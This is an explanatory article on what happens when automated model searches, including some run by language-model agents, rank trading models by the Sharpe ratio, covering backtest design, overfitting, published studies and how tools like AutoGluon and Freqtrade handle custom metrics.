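# What happens when an automated model search maximises a Sharpe ratio

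## What does it mean to give a model search a financial goal?

Automated machine learning (AutoML) software tries many predictive models and settings and keeps the best by a stated metric, which saves data scientists the slow work of choosing and tuning a model by hand. The metric is often a measure of predictive accuracy, but many tools accept any number the user can compute. People who trade on a model's predictions often supply a financial metric, usually the Sharpe ratio, which compares an investment's average return with how much that return varied. The software then looks for the model whose predictions would have produced the highest Sharpe ratio on past prices, though that model may not be a good investment.

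### How an AutoML search works

The search space is the range of options a search can try. It usually covers the type of model and its hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training begins, such as the number of trees in a forest of decision trees. According to *Benchmark and Survey of Automated Machine Learning Frameworks* (2019), Thornton and colleagues posed the two choices as a single problem in 2013, and many later researchers have followed them. The survey describes the search space as a tree whose root is the choice of algorithm. Each branch holds only the settings that matter for that algorithm, since a neural network's learning rate is irrelevant once the search has picked a forest.

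The search method determines which candidate to evaluate next, and each candidate evaluated is a trial. Usually no formula links a model's settings to its performance, as *Why Should I Choose You?* (2022) notes, so the software has to train the model, read off a score and pick again. Grid search works through a regular grid of settings, and *The Technological Emergence of AutoML* (2022) found it in about a third of the tools it surveyed. Random search picks settings at random. Bayesian optimisation uses the trials so far to build a quick-to-compute statistical approximation of the score, which it uses to choose the next trial. Evolutionary methods keep the best performers and recombine them. Both Bayesian optimisation and evolutionary methods concentrate their trials where the score has already been high, which is efficient if the score is sound.

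A model nearly always does better on the data it learned from than on fresh data, so the search scores each trial on separate validation data. It ranks the trials by a number called the objective metric. *Task Selection for AutoML System Evaluation* (2022) describes a production system whose search space runs from linear models to neural networks. An optimiser called Vizier proposes the settings, and the metric is the AUC on the validation data, which is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. For simplicity, the paper covers only yes-or-no predictions, but it notes that its work carries over to any single-number measure of quality.

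That generality allows a search to pursue a financial goal. *The Technological Emergence of AutoML* observes that companies like to define success in their own business terms. A custom metric lets them do so, though tools differ in what they do with it. *Quant 4.0* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a proposal for automating quantitative investment, lists the Sharpe ratio among the usual criteria for an automated search for trading factors (formulas that pick out promising assets). Investment firms were running such searches with people well before they had the software. In the "alpha factories" that *Quant 4.0* describes, hundreds or even thousands of researchers search financial data for factors, and the firm rewards those whose factors show high simulated returns and high Sharpe ratios.

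### From a prediction to a Sharpe ratio

Take an invented model that predicts, each evening, the next day's return on a share index. A fixed rule turns the prediction into a position. If the prediction is above 0.10%, the trader buys. If it is below −0.10%, the trader sells short, which is a bet that gains when the price falls. Anything in between means staying out of the market. Traders call a prediction that they use in this way a signal. (A real firm has more steps here: Guo and colleagues treat the size of each holding and the placing of orders as separate problems.) Eight days might go like this, with all returns in per cent:

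| Day | Prediction | Position | Index return | Strategy return | After trading costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.30 | buy | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.75 |
| 2 | +0.20 | buy | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.50 |
| 3 | −0.25 | sell | −0.6 | +0.6 | +0.50 |
| 4 | +0.05 | out | +0.4 | 0.0 | −0.05 |
| 5 | −0.15 | sell | +0.7 | −0.7 | −0.75 |
| 6 | +0.40 | buy | +0.9 | +0.9 | +0.80 |
| 7 | −0.20 | sell | −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.20 |
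| 8 | +0.15 | buy | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.70 |

William Sharpe introduced his ratio in 1966 under the name "reward-to-variability ratio", and it has since become the industry standard for measuring return against risk, as Kidd (2011), in *The Sharpe Ratio and the Information Ratio*, explains. Applied to past returns, the formula is:

Sharpe ratio = (average return − risk-free rate) ÷ standard deviation of returns

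The risk-free rate is what the investor could have earned without taking risk, and the standard deviation measures how widely the returns scatter around their average. Suppose the risk-free rate is zero. Before costs, the eight strategy returns add up to 0.8%, so the average is 0.1% a day. The squared distances from that average add up to 2.92. Dividing by seven (one less than the number of days, as is usual for a sample) gives 0.417, whose square root is the standard deviation, 0.646%. The daily Sharpe ratio is therefore 0.1 ÷ 0.646, or 0.155.

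People nearly always quote the ratio per year. Over a year of about 252 trading days, the average return grows 252-fold, but the standard deviation grows only by a factor of √252, because good and bad days partly cancel. The ratio therefore grows by a factor of √252, or about 15.9, which gives an annualised Sharpe ratio of 2.46 in the example.

This scaling is a convention that assumes daily returns are independent of one another. Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, shows that the equivalent step for monthly figures, multiplying by √12, is not valid in general. Bednarek, Patel and Ramezani (2018), in *Time Aggregation of Sharpe Ratio A Better Extrapolation Rule*, add that the scaling ignores compounding. This hardly matters for the search, because multiplying every candidate's daily ratio by the same constant leaves their order unchanged, but it could mislead a reader who takes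 "2.46" as a forecast of the coming year.

### The backtest and its two windows

A backtest simulates how a strategy would have traded on past data. For each day, it gives the model only what a trader could have known that evening, then records the position and the return. The table above would be a very short backtest if it held real past prices. An AutoML search with a Sharpe ratio as its metric runs at least one backtest for every trial. It trains the candidate, passes the predictions through the trading rule, computes the ratio and ranks the candidate by it.

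The data have to stay in time order. Analysts in many other fields prefer cross-validation, which cuts the data into blocks and validates the model on each block in turn after training it on the others. With prices, this would train some models on later years and score them on earlier ones. Guo and colleagues therefore recommend splitting the series into consecutive blocks for training, validation and testing. With data from 2010 to 2020, for instance, the search might train each candidate on 2010–2015 and compare the candidates on 2016–2018. The period used for this comparison is the design window. The user can keep 2019–2020 as a held-out window, a later period that plays no part in the search and is used only to judge its choice.

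The winning model's Sharpe ratio in the design window is the highest of many, so some of it may come from luck. In the held-out window, the user tests only one model, picked beforehand, so selection does not inflate its ratio in the same way. But if the user dislikes the held-out result, adjusts the search space and runs the search again, the held-out years have begun to influence the choice and no longer provide an independent check on it.

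### Where the score parts from the goal

An investor presumably wants to be wealthier in the future, after costs, at a risk they can bear. Nobody can compute that today, so the search uses a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for the intended goal. The Sharpe ratio of past simulated returns takes seconds to compute and is a sensible proxy in many ways. It accounts for both the size of the returns and how much they varied, and a model with no predictive value has no systematic way of scoring well on it. But it replaces the future with the past, real trading with a simulation, and risk with a standard deviation, and each of these substitutions can make the score a less accurate measure of the goal.

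Sharpe designed the ratio to be forward-looking, dividing an expected return by an expected variability. Kidd recounts how its users later applied it to historical returns. Lo stresses that the two expectations are unknown, so a ratio computed from history is only an estimate, with an error of its own. In the example, the error is larger than the estimate. If the model's call on day 8 alone were reversed, so that it gained 0.6% instead of losing 0.6%, the annualised ratio would jump from 2.46 to 6.64. A real evaluation would use more than eight days of data, but the error shrinks slowly. If daily returns are independent, the standard error of an annualised Sharpe ratio is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of years, which is still about 0.5 after four years. Even a perfect measurement of the past would not be enough to predict future performance, because markets change.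 Guo and colleagues note that the distribution of returns shifts over time, and therefore advise retraining models periodically.

Trading costs money, and the table's last column assumes a charge of 0.05% of the value traded. A switch from buying to selling short counts double, because the trader has to close one position and open the opposite one. The example strategy changes position often. Over the eight days the charges come to 0.55%, out of a total gain of 0.80%, and the annualised Sharpe ratio drops from 2.46 to 0.79. A careful backtest can include such charges, but it is harder to include the effect of the strategy's own orders. A large purchase pushes the price up against the buyer, and historical prices don't reflect orders that were never placed. This effect grows with the sum invested. Guo and colleagues argue that no strategy can combine high return, low risk and room for a great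 deal of money. Some fast-trading strategies have excellent and stable returns but can rarely absorb more than several billion dollars. The Sharpe ratio doesn't measure this capacity, so a search that ranks strategies by the ratio alone ignores it.

The ratio's denominator, the standard deviation, captures only one dimension of risk. Kidd points out that unusually large gains raise it just as unusually large losses do, and she considers the ratio unsuitable for investments with lopsided returns. López de Prado (2017) explains in *The Sharp Razor* that the ratio overstates the skill behind strategies prone to rare, extreme losses and understates it where the extreme returns are mostly gains. The ratio also ignores the order of the returns. The three losing days in the example could have come in a row, for a fall of about 1.8%, without changing the ratio. It would also be the same if the trader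 had doubled every position with borrowed money (still at a risk-free rate of zero), although every loss would be twice as large.

Some of this comes from the goal itself rather than from poor data or careless simulation. In a theoretical study, Cvitanić and Lazrak (2010) found that a money manager who maximises the Sharpe ratio over a fixed period tends to take more risk late in the period after doing badly early on, and less after doing well. An investor who has just lost money may want to take less risk.

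The general problem with using a proxy as a target is called Goodhart's law, and it comes from monetary policy. Around 1970 Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, helped to estimate a relation between the public's demand for money, incomes and interest rates. The relation looked stable, and the Bank cited it to argue for using interest rates instead of direct controls on lending. Within a couple of years the relation had broken down. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, recalls that the same thing happened in most developed countries, and that the breakdown was almost always worst for the measure of money that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. He generalised from this in what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference in Australia, writing that a statistical regularity will collapse once a government relies on it for control. The best-known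 wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article on the auditing of British universities, *‘Improving ratings’*.

Goodhart had real regularities in mind, not flukes. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart’s Law?*, illustrates this with wedding rings. Ring sales in one season predict weddings and, after a while, births, but a government that restricted ring sales to slow population growth would find that couples married without them. A model search can fail in the same way if maximising the score breaks a link between score and goal that used to hold. It can also fail because the winning ratio was a fluke from the start. Later writers use the term "Goodhart's law" for that case too, along with several others.

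## Why not simply maximise accuracy?

The obvious alternative to a Sharpe ratio is accuracy, the share of days on which a model correctly predicts whether the price will rise or fall. It can be calculated without assumptions about trading costs, and a single extreme day barely affects it. But it counts every day equally, while an investor's wealth depends far more on the days when prices move a lot.

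### One large move in ten days

Suppose a share index moves by 0.2% on nine days out of ten and by 3% on the other. Each day, a trader buys if a model predicts a rise and sells short if it predicts a fall, with no trading costs. Model A gets the nine small moves right and the large one wrong, so the trader gains 1.8% and loses 3%, ending 1.2% down. Model B gets the large move and three small ones right, and the trader ends 2.4% up.

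| Model | Accuracy | Total return | Annualised Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: right on the nine small moves | 90% | −1.2% | −1.9 |
| B: right on the large move and three small ones | 40% | +2.4% | 3.9 |
| B, had it missed the large move | 30% | −3.6% | −6.0 |

A search that ranks models by accuracy would pick A even though the investor would have been better off with B, which is the basic argument for using a financial metric.

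In the last row of the table, one changed call takes B's Sharpe ratio from 3.9 to −6.0, while its accuracy falls by only ten points. Every model that gets the large day right makes money here, because nine small losses total only 1.8%, and every model that gets it wrong loses money. A model that tosses a coin each day therefore has an even chance of a profit and a 46% chance of doing at least as well as B. It would reach 90% accuracy only about once in 93 attempts. So B's profit is almost no evidence of skill, but A's accuracy is fairly good evidence that it can predict small moves.

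If a model is equally likely to be right on days with small and large moves, its total return is a noisier measure of its skill than its accuracy is. Total return over these ten days carries as much information about skill as accuracy over about two and a half days. (The figure is the square of the summed moves, 4.8², divided by the sum of their squares, 9.36.) But a model might be good at large moves and useless at small ones, and accuracy would barely reflect that. Which metric is better depends partly on where the skill lies, and the user of a search doesn't know that in advance.

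Real returns can be just as lopsided. *Deep Learning for Options Trading* (Tan, Roberts and Zohren, 2024) studied straddles, pairs of options that pay off when a share moves far in either direction. Across nearly 30,000 options on large American companies, the average monthly return was +1.41%, but the median was −15.61%. A model that always predicted a loss would have been right more than half the time, but a trader who used those predictions to sell every straddle would have lost money on average, even before costs.

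### Forecast error and profit

Accuracy ignores the size of a move. Squared error, the usual score for a numerical forecast, accounts for it by averaging the squared gap between the predicted and actual returns, but it can still give a better score to a forecast that loses money. Suppose the index rises by 0.2%. A forecast of −0.1% misses by 0.3 percentage points and a forecast of +1.0% misses by 0.8, so the first has the smaller squared error. But a trader who follows the first forecast bets on a fall and loses money, while one who follows the second makes a profit.

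The economists Leitch and Tanner compared forecast error with profit in 1991, well before automated searches became common, and found the usual error measures a poor guide to what a forecast would earn. In 1997 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio advised training models on a financial measure instead, in *Using a Financial Training Criterion Rather than a Prediction Criterion*. Koshiyama, Blumberg and colleagues (2020), in *QuantNet*, cite Bengio's paper among their reasons for preferring the Sharpe ratio, and say that minimising squared error is necessary but not sufficient for maximising profit. "Necessary" seems too strong, because if a trader buys or sells based only on the sign of the forecast, any model with the right signs earns the maximum, however wrong its sizes are.

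### Training networks on the Sharpe ratio

Training a neural network means repeatedly adjusting its weights to reduce a number called the loss. To maximise the Sharpe ratio, researchers use its negative as the loss. The network then outputs a position instead of a forecast, anywhere from −1 (fully short) to +1 (fully long). Nobody can give it the "correct" position for each day, so it learns from the Sharpe ratio its positions would have produced.

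Lim, Zohren and Roberts (2019), in *Enhancing Time Series Momentum Strategies Using Deep Neural Networks*, came close to a controlled comparison of the objectives. They used prices from 1990 to 2015 for 88 futures contracts (agreements to trade a commodity, bond or currency at a later date). They trained four kinds of model on each of four losses: the Sharpe ratio, the average return, squared error, and a classification loss for predicting whether the price would rise or fall. For each combination, a random search tried 50 settings and kept the one with the best loss on the most recent tenth of the training data. They repeated this every five years and tested the chosen models on the next five years, which the search had not used.

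These are the Sharpe ratios for 1995–2015, before trading costs:

| Model | Trained on Sharpe ratio | On average return | On squared error | On direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.09 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 0.30 |
| Two-layer network | 1.38 | 1.49 | 0.84 | 0.08 |
| WaveNet (convolutional network) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| LSTM (network with a memory) | 2.80 | 1.17 | 0.67 | 0.30 |

Training on the Sharpe ratio beat training on squared error in every row of the table. The gap for the linear model is much smaller than the standard error of each figure, which is roughly 0.2, but the gap for the LSTM is very large. A rule that buys whatever rose over the past year and sells whatever fell scored 1.19, beating every forecasting model in the table and two of the four models trained on the Sharpe ratio.

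The LSTM won because its returns were steady. It earned 4.5% a year with a standard deviation of 1.6% when trained on the Sharpe ratio. Training it on average return instead raised the return to 5.4%, but also raised the standard deviation to 4.6%.

The comparison is flawed, however, because the forecasting models had to go fully long or fully short according to the sign of their forecast, while the other models could take partial positions. The table therefore mixes the effect of the loss with the effect of position sizing. A forecaster that bet less when its forecast was weak might have closed some of the gap. The networks trained on average return could also take partial positions, yet the LSTM trained this way scored only 1.17, which suggests that including risk in the objective accounted for most of the gap for the LSTM. But the two-layer network did slightly better when trained on average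 return than on the Sharpe ratio, so this may not be a general pattern.

In the experiment, the models trained on direction had positive returns on only 50–51% of days, against 59.6% for the LSTM trained on the Sharpe ratio. They were bad at predicting direction, unlike the model in the ten-day example, which was accurate but lost money. The result therefore counts against those particular models more than against accuracy as a goal.

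The original Sharpe ratio loss also ignored trading costs. All the machine-learning models traded heavily, about ten times as much as a strategy that held every contract. The LSTM trained on the Sharpe ratio stayed ahead of the simple rules only while trading cost no more than 0.02–0.03% of the value traded. At 0.10%, which Lim and colleagues treat as an extreme case, its Sharpe ratio fell to −5.31, while the rule based on the past year's return still earned 0.86. The network had learned to exploit price movements too small to cover that cost. When the researchers charged it for its trades during training, its Sharpe ratio rose to 0.91.

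*QuantNet* applied the same idea to 3,103 stocks in 58 markets. Its networks share one component across all the markets, so that a market with little data can benefit from data on the others. The median Sharpe ratio per stock was 0.355, compared with 0.307 for the best version without sharing and 0.235 for the best traditional rule. The versions with and without sharing were both trained on the Sharpe ratio, and Koshiyama and colleagues trained no equivalent network on squared error, so the comparison tests the sharing rather than the choice of loss. The paper also doesn't mention trading costs.

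The gain from sharing is uncertain. The 0.355 comes from the best of 16 configurations, and ten of the 16 did worse than the best version without sharing. The paper describes the final 752 days of data as a validation set in one place and a holdout set in another, so it is hard to tell whether the winning configuration was ever tested on data that wasn't used to choose it.

The more recent *DeePM* (Wood, Roberts and Zohren, 2026) trained networks to trade 50 futures and currency contracts and tested them on 2010–2025. The training loss includes estimated trading costs, which vary by contract. It combines the Sharpe ratio over the whole training sample with a penalty for poor performance in the sample's worst stretches. After costs, the system earned a Sharpe ratio of 0.93, compared with 0.50 for passively holding every contract.

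Wood and colleagues also report six two-stage strategies, which produce a signal and then use a separate formula to turn it into a portfolio. These earned between −0.07 and 0.47 after costs. But their signals were simple trend rules, so they differ from the large neural network in complexity as well as in objective. The paper doesn't include the same network trained on squared error.

The variants of the system are more informative about the Sharpe ratio as a training loss:

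| Training loss | Sharpe ratio before costs | After costs |
|---|---|---|
| Full loss, charging half the estimated costs | 1.29 | 0.93 |
| Without the worst-stretch penalty | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Full loss, charging no costs | 1.17 | 0.56 |
| Full loss, charging all the estimated costs | 0.81 | 0.70 |

After costs, a network trained on the Sharpe ratio alone was therefore not far ahead of passive holding. Charging nothing for trades produced a network that traded too much, and charging the full cost produced one that traded too little. The paper's explanation is that the final system averages the positions of 25 networks, so some of their unnecessary trades cancel out and each can be trained with a lighter penalty. This is plausible, but all these figures come from the same test years and no variant in the paper beats the headline version, so some of its lead over the others could come from picking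 the version that happened to do best in those years.

Three of these four studies also share two authors, Roberts and Zohren at Oxford. The comparison with squared error would be more convincing if a group with no attachment to the method had run it.

### Is a higher Sharpe ratio stronger evidence?

*DeePM* also offers a statistical argument for the Sharpe ratio. A t-statistic measures how many standard errors an average lies above zero, and researchers use it to judge whether a result could easily be chance. For n daily returns:

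t = average return ÷ (standard deviation ÷ √n) = √n × daily Sharpe ratio

With a risk-free rate of zero and a fixed number of returns n, the t-statistic of the mean return is proportional to the Sharpe ratio. If the ratio is annualised, t equals the ratio times the square root of the number of years. *DeePM*'s Sharpe ratio of 0.93 over 16 years gives t = 0.93 × 4 = 3.72, close to the 3.69 that the paper reports after correcting for dependence between returns. Wood and colleagues conclude that training on the ratio steers the network towards statistically robust profits and away from lucky outliers.

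For a single strategy, the Sharpe ratio does somewhat limit the effect of one large gain. Model B's 2.4% gain has a t-statistic of only 0.77, well short of the value of about 2 that researchers usually require. Even a model that called all ten days correctly would get just 1.71, because the one large gain raises the standard deviation along with the average. A search that ranks by total return would not make this adjustment for volatility.

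After a search has compared many models, the one with the highest Sharpe ratio still has the highest t-statistic, because that follows from algebra. But the t-statistic can no longer be interpreted in the usual way. The threshold of 2 is meant for one strategy, chosen before anyone looked at its results. A strategy with no skill exceeds it about 2.3% of the time. With 100 such strategies whose returns are unrelated, the chance that at least one exceeds it is 1 − 0.977¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, so the best of them would probably look significant despite having no skill. Network training makes this harder to correct, because each adjustment of the weights produces a slightly different strategy, and there is no obvious way to count how many the process has compared.

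A search that maximises a t-statistic in its design window will therefore accept a high value from skill or luck, whichever is easier to find, so its results may not be robust. *DeePM*'s t-statistic of 3.69 is more reliable because it comes from later years that the network did not train on. But it tests only whether the strategy's return was above zero, and passive holding also earned a positive return. The t-statistic for the return in excess of passive holding was 1.85, and 0.84 for the version trained on the Sharpe ratio alone.

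### Forecast first, decide afterwards

Many people would still rather fit the best possible forecast first and then decide how to trade on it. One practical advantage is that the trader can change the trading rule without retraining the model if trading costs double or the investor wants less risk. The trader can also check the forecast and the rule separately, which makes it easier to find out what went wrong after a bad year.

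Squared error also has a statistical advantage over profit. It changes whenever a prediction moves closer to or further from the actual return, so every day's data help to refine the model. Under a rule that only buys or sells, profit changes only when a prediction crosses zero. Forecasts of +0.05% and +1.0% lead to the same trade and the same profit, so the profit can't show which was closer to the actual return. Varying the position with the forecast makes this problem less severe, but the result still depends heavily on a few days with large gains or losses.

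The case for training directly on profit is strongest when the model is too simple to forecast well everywhere. For example, an indicator might take the values 0, 1 and 2 equally often, with average next-day returns of −0.1%, −0.1% and +1.0% respectively. A straight line fitted by minimising squared error predicts about −0.28%, +0.27% and +0.82%, so the model buys after a 1, when it should sell. Over three days, one with each value, its expected total return is 1.0%, although 1.2% was available. A rising line that crosses zero between 1 and 2 would have a larger squared error but get every trade right. If the model can instead make a separate prediction for each value, minimising squared error also gets all three signs right, and the advantage of training on profit disappears.

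Elmachtoub and co-authors have studied this choice in general, and call the two-stage approach "estimate-then-optimise". Broadly, with plenty of data, forecasting first does better if the family of models includes the true one, and training directly on the decision does better if it doesn't. In financial markets, nobody thinks they have the true model of returns, which favours direct training. But data are also scarce relative to the noise, which makes a noisy objective especially easy to overfit.

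The results of a two-stage strategy also depend on how well the second stage is done. The worst two-stage strategy in *DeePM* fed a trend signal into mean-variance optimisation, a standard formula that balances expected return against risk. It scored −0.07 after costs, which Wood and colleagues blame on the formula's tendency to magnify small errors in its inputs. Before costs, however, it scored 0.55, slightly more than passive holding, so the damage must have come mostly through excessive trading. Adding a penalty for changing positions raised the score after costs to 0.47, without changing the signal or training it on a financial score.

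An AutoML search can also combine the approaches by fitting each candidate as a forecaster and using the Sharpe ratio only to choose among the fitted models. Lim and colleagues didn't test this. Their search used the same loss to train the models and to pick the winner, so the 2.80 for their LSTM is not a good estimate of what a user would gain by changing only the ranking metric.

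## What does the search tool do with the score?

When a user gives a general-purpose AutoML tool a Sharpe ratio as its metric, the tool often still fits each model with squared error or a classification loss. It then uses the Sharpe ratio to choose among the fitted models.

The practical reason is that boosted trees and neural networks learn from the slope of the loss, which is how much the loss changes when a prediction moves slightly. Under a rule that only buys or sells, a slight move rarely changes a trade, so the slope is zero and the model has nothing to learn from. A network that outputs a partial position avoids this problem. The code libraries fynance and Macrosynergy both supply a negative Sharpe ratio as a loss for such networks, but the user has to build and train the network.

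In the usual setup, the search tool uses the Sharpe ratio mainly to choose between fitted models. It does this at several points before the final ranking, but choosing a model can't give that model any skill.

### Where the metric acts

Boosting adds trees one at a time, and a neural network passes over its training data many times. After each tree or pass, the tool can compute the metric on the validation data, stop when the metric no longer improves, and keep the best version. This is called early stopping. In Kumo's AutoML service, the *tune_metric* setting controls both early stopping and the choice of the final model.

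A Bayesian or evolutionary search also uses the metric to choose which settings to try next. Some tools depend less on this kind of search. According to *Tuning an AutoGluon-Tabular model*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, users of the open-source library AutoGluon don't need to search over settings, because the library gets its performance from combining models.

An ensemble combines models, usually by taking a weighted average of their predictions. The tool picks weights that score well on the validation data, so a custom metric can determine how much each model counts. A small AutoGluon demonstration used four models to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. All the weight went to one of them, a boosted-tree model called CatBoost.

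For a yes-or-no prediction, the tool may also adjust the decision threshold, the probability above which it predicts "yes". In the same demonstration, AutoGluon skipped this step because it had only 200 validation rows, and its minimum is 10,000 to avoid overfitting. For one daily price series, 10,000 rows would be about 40 years of validation data.

Finally, the tool ranks the finished models. CatBoost was the most accurate of the four on separate test data but came third by AUC, so ranking the same models by AUC on those data would have produced a different winner.

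Together, these steps involve more comparisons than there are trials. A search with 50 trials of 200 training rounds each could compute the metric 10,000 times on the same validation data, even before it sets any weights or thresholds. Successive rounds produce similar models, so these are far fewer than 10,000 independent attempts, but a high score by luck is still more likely than with 50. Anyone who later corrects the winner's score for the number of trials has to decide what counts as a trial.

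### What the tools accept

AutoGluon accepts almost any metric. The user writes a function that takes two arrays, the true values and the predictions, and returns a single number. The user also declares whether higher is better, what the best possible value is, and whether the function needs classes, probabilities or numerical predictions.

According to AutoGluon's documentation, the tool will look for the worst model instead of the best if the user wrongly specifies whether higher scores are better. The mistake is easy to make with a Sharpe ratio because code for training networks returns the ratio with its sign reversed. A user who copies such a function and declares that higher is better will get the strategy with the lowest Sharpe ratio.

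AutoGluon calculates a model's error as the metric's best possible value, which the user declares, minus the model's score. The best possible value is 1 for accuracy, but a Sharpe ratio has no maximum. If the user declares 3, a model that scores 4 has an error of −1, and if the user declares infinity, every model has an infinite error. Ranking models by score still works, but the error no longer means much.

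Amazon's hosted service, SageMaker Autopilot, offers a fixed list of metrics to optimise. AWS's *AutoMLJobObjective* gives 17 valid names, including accuracy, AUC and several kinds of forecast error, and none is financial. The default is mean squared error for numerical predictions and F1, which combines precision and recall, for yes-or-no predictions. Red Hat's *AutoML evaluation metrics* describes a similar list. Users of these services can still compute a Sharpe ratio for each finished model and choose by that, but the ratio then has no influence on which models the search tries.

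Freqtrade, an open-source program for trading cryptocurrencies, has a built-in Sharpe objective. Its search mainly tunes the parameters of a trading strategy, so it doesn't necessarily need a separate forecasting loss. The scoring function in *hyperopt_loss_sharpe.py* receives a table of simulated trades, the number of trades, and the start and end dates. It returns a lower number for a better result, the opposite of AutoGluon's convention. Users can also write their own objective. The template in *sample_hyperopt_loss.py* includes a target of 600 trades and an expected maximum profit, which users should adapt to their strategy.

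A tool that divides by a measure of variation also needs a rule for when the variation is zero. Freqtrade's daily Sortino objective, whose code appears on Code Climate, uses the Sortino ratio, which resembles the Sharpe ratio but counts only downside variation. If there is none, the code sets the ratio to −20, with a comment that this is "NOT optimal". This stops a strategy that never trades from winning, but it also gives −20 to a strategy that trades and never has a losing day.

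The fynance loss instead adds a small constant to the standard deviation. Suppose the constant is 0.000001 and a strategy earns exactly 0.01% every day. Its daily ratio is then about 100, which would beat any realistic competitor, while a strategy that never trades gets zero. A perfectly steady strategy's score therefore depends on a line of code that few users will read. Freqtrade's rule applies only when the standard deviation is exactly zero, so a strategy whose returns vary very slightly can still get an enormous ratio.

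### Why a Sharpe ratio fits these interfaces badly

AutoGluon's scoring function sees only true values and predictions. If the model predicts whether a price will rise or fall, the true values are ones and zeros, and a rise of 3% looks the same as a rise of 0.1%. The function could count each correct call as a gain of 1 and each wrong one as a loss of 1. But for a model with accuracy p, the ratio would then be:

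daily ratio = (2p − 1) ÷ (2 × √(p(1 − p)))

The score depends only on the model's accuracy, p, and rises with it, so the search would rank models exactly as it would by accuracy. A model with 55% accuracy would get an annualised "Sharpe ratio" of about 1.6, regardless of what the trader had earned.

The user can avoid this problem by making the model predict returns, so that the true values are returns. That works for a single asset. With 300 stocks, each row is one stock on one day, and the function needs the dates to combine the rows into a daily portfolio return, but the two arrays don't contain dates. Freqtrade's table of trades is a better input for this purpose.

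Many tools select validation rows at random by default, which breaks the time order that a backtest needs. If a model predicts the return over the next five days, Tuesday's target shares four of its five days with Monday's, so training on Monday's row gives away most of the answer for Tuesday. This is a form of leakage, the use of information in a backtest that would not have been available at the time of the trade. Random selection also distorts trading costs, because they depend on the previous day's position.

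Even if the rows stay in order, many tools score a model on several blocks of data, called folds, and average the results. This is harmless for accuracy. A model that gets 60% right in one fold and 50% in another of equal size gets 55% right overall. The average of two Sharpe ratios, however, is generally not the Sharpe ratio of the combined returns. The table shows two invented strategies, with each cell giving the mean daily return, the standard deviation and the resulting daily ratio:

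| Strategy | Fold 1 | Fold 2 | Average of the two ratios | Ratio over all days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.1% ÷ 0.1% = 1.0 | −0.1% ÷ 1% = −0.1 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Y | 0.05% ÷ 0.5% = 0.1 | 0.05% ÷ 0.5% = 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Strategy X gains as much in the first fold as it loses in the second, so its total profit is zero. (With compounding and 250 days in each fold, the investor would lose about 1.3%.) Yet its average ratio of 0.45 annualises to a Sharpe ratio of about 7, and a search that averages over folds would rank it above Y, which makes money in both. The average gives each fold's ratio the same weight, so a gain in a calm period can outweigh an equal loss in a turbulent one. The remedy is to join the returns from all the folds and compute one ratio, if the tool supports this.

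### Using the Sharpe ratio only for the threshold

A search can also leave out the Sharpe ratio until the last step. *Quantum vs. Classical Machine Learning* (Ahmad, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach in a benchmark comparing an ordinary LSTM with a "quantum" version, in which simulated quantum circuits replace parts of the network. Both predicted whether the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, would rise the next day.

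The researchers fitted the networks with a classification loss on the first 70% of the data in each period. They used the next 10% for early stopping and the following 10% to choose among network sizes, both by AUC. On the last 10% they set two thresholds, one above which the strategy buys and one below which it sells short. They tried values from 0.5 to 0.9 for the first and from 0.1 to 0.5 for the second, and kept the pair with the highest Sharpe ratio after a 0.05% charge for each change of position. Then they tested the result on a separate period. (One passage in the paper describes the final models as also chosen by Sharpe ratio on the last slice, which doesn't match the rest of the description.)

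| Test period | AUC, ordinary | AUC, quantum | Sharpe ratio, ordinary | Sharpe ratio, quantum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2009 | 0.533 | 0.545 | −0.05 | 0.39 |
| 2018–2019 | 0.507 | 0.517 | 0.50 | 1.26 |
| 2020–2021 | 0.518 | 0.529 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| 2022–2024 | 0.535 | 0.543 | 1.52 | −0.69 |

The quantum network had the higher AUC in every period but the higher Sharpe ratio in only two. In 2022–2024 it lost 15% a year while the ordinary network gained 35%. Ahmad and colleagues blame the thresholds, which they think did not carry over from the calibration slice to the test period.

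That may be right. If the slice was a tenth of a two-year period, as the description suggests, it held about 50 days, and the standard error of an annualised Sharpe ratio over 50 days is about 2.2. Thresholds chosen on so little data could easily have been lucky. But the AUC differences are also tiny. Over three years of daily data, the standard error of an AUC is about 0.02, more than twice the gap between the networks in the last period, so there is little reason to think the quantum network was really better at ranking days. The benchmark also has no version with fixed thresholds, so it can't show whether calibrating by Sharpe ratio helped or hurt.

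By design, the Sharpe ratio can't affect the fitting, the stopping point or, according to the main description, the choice of network. The search tool therefore uses it to adjust only two numbers. But these numbers determine when the strategy trades, and the results may depend heavily on them.

### Searches run by language models

In newer systems, a large language model does part of the search. It proposes a candidate, runs the code and uses the result to choose what to try next. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) points out that such an agent runs dozens of implicit backtests before its operator sees any number, and that researchers in this area rarely correct for them.

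*Structured Agentic Workflows for Financial Time-Series Modeling with LLMs and Reflective Feedback* (Ang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes TS-Agent, which minimises forecast error instead of maximising a financial score. The agent uses a library of past cases to shortlist forecasting models from a bank of five, then edits the training code and settings. It keeps an edit if the error falls and otherwise goes back to the previous version. In one example with ten American stocks, it shortlisted two models and cut the average percentage error of the better one from 3.41% to 1.86%. Ang and colleagues don't give the number of edits, beyond a "small number" in the warm-up phase and a larger one afterwards.

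The Sharpe ratio appears only in the evaluation. For cryptocurrencies, the researchers computed one Sharpe ratio from the predicted prices and another from the actual prices, and reported the difference. TS-Agent's best result was 0.378, against 0.402 for AutoGluon. This difference measures whether the forecasts look as volatile and as profitable as the real market, although the researchers call it trading performance. A forecast with all the right daily returns in the wrong order would have a difference of zero, but trading on it could still lose money on most trades.

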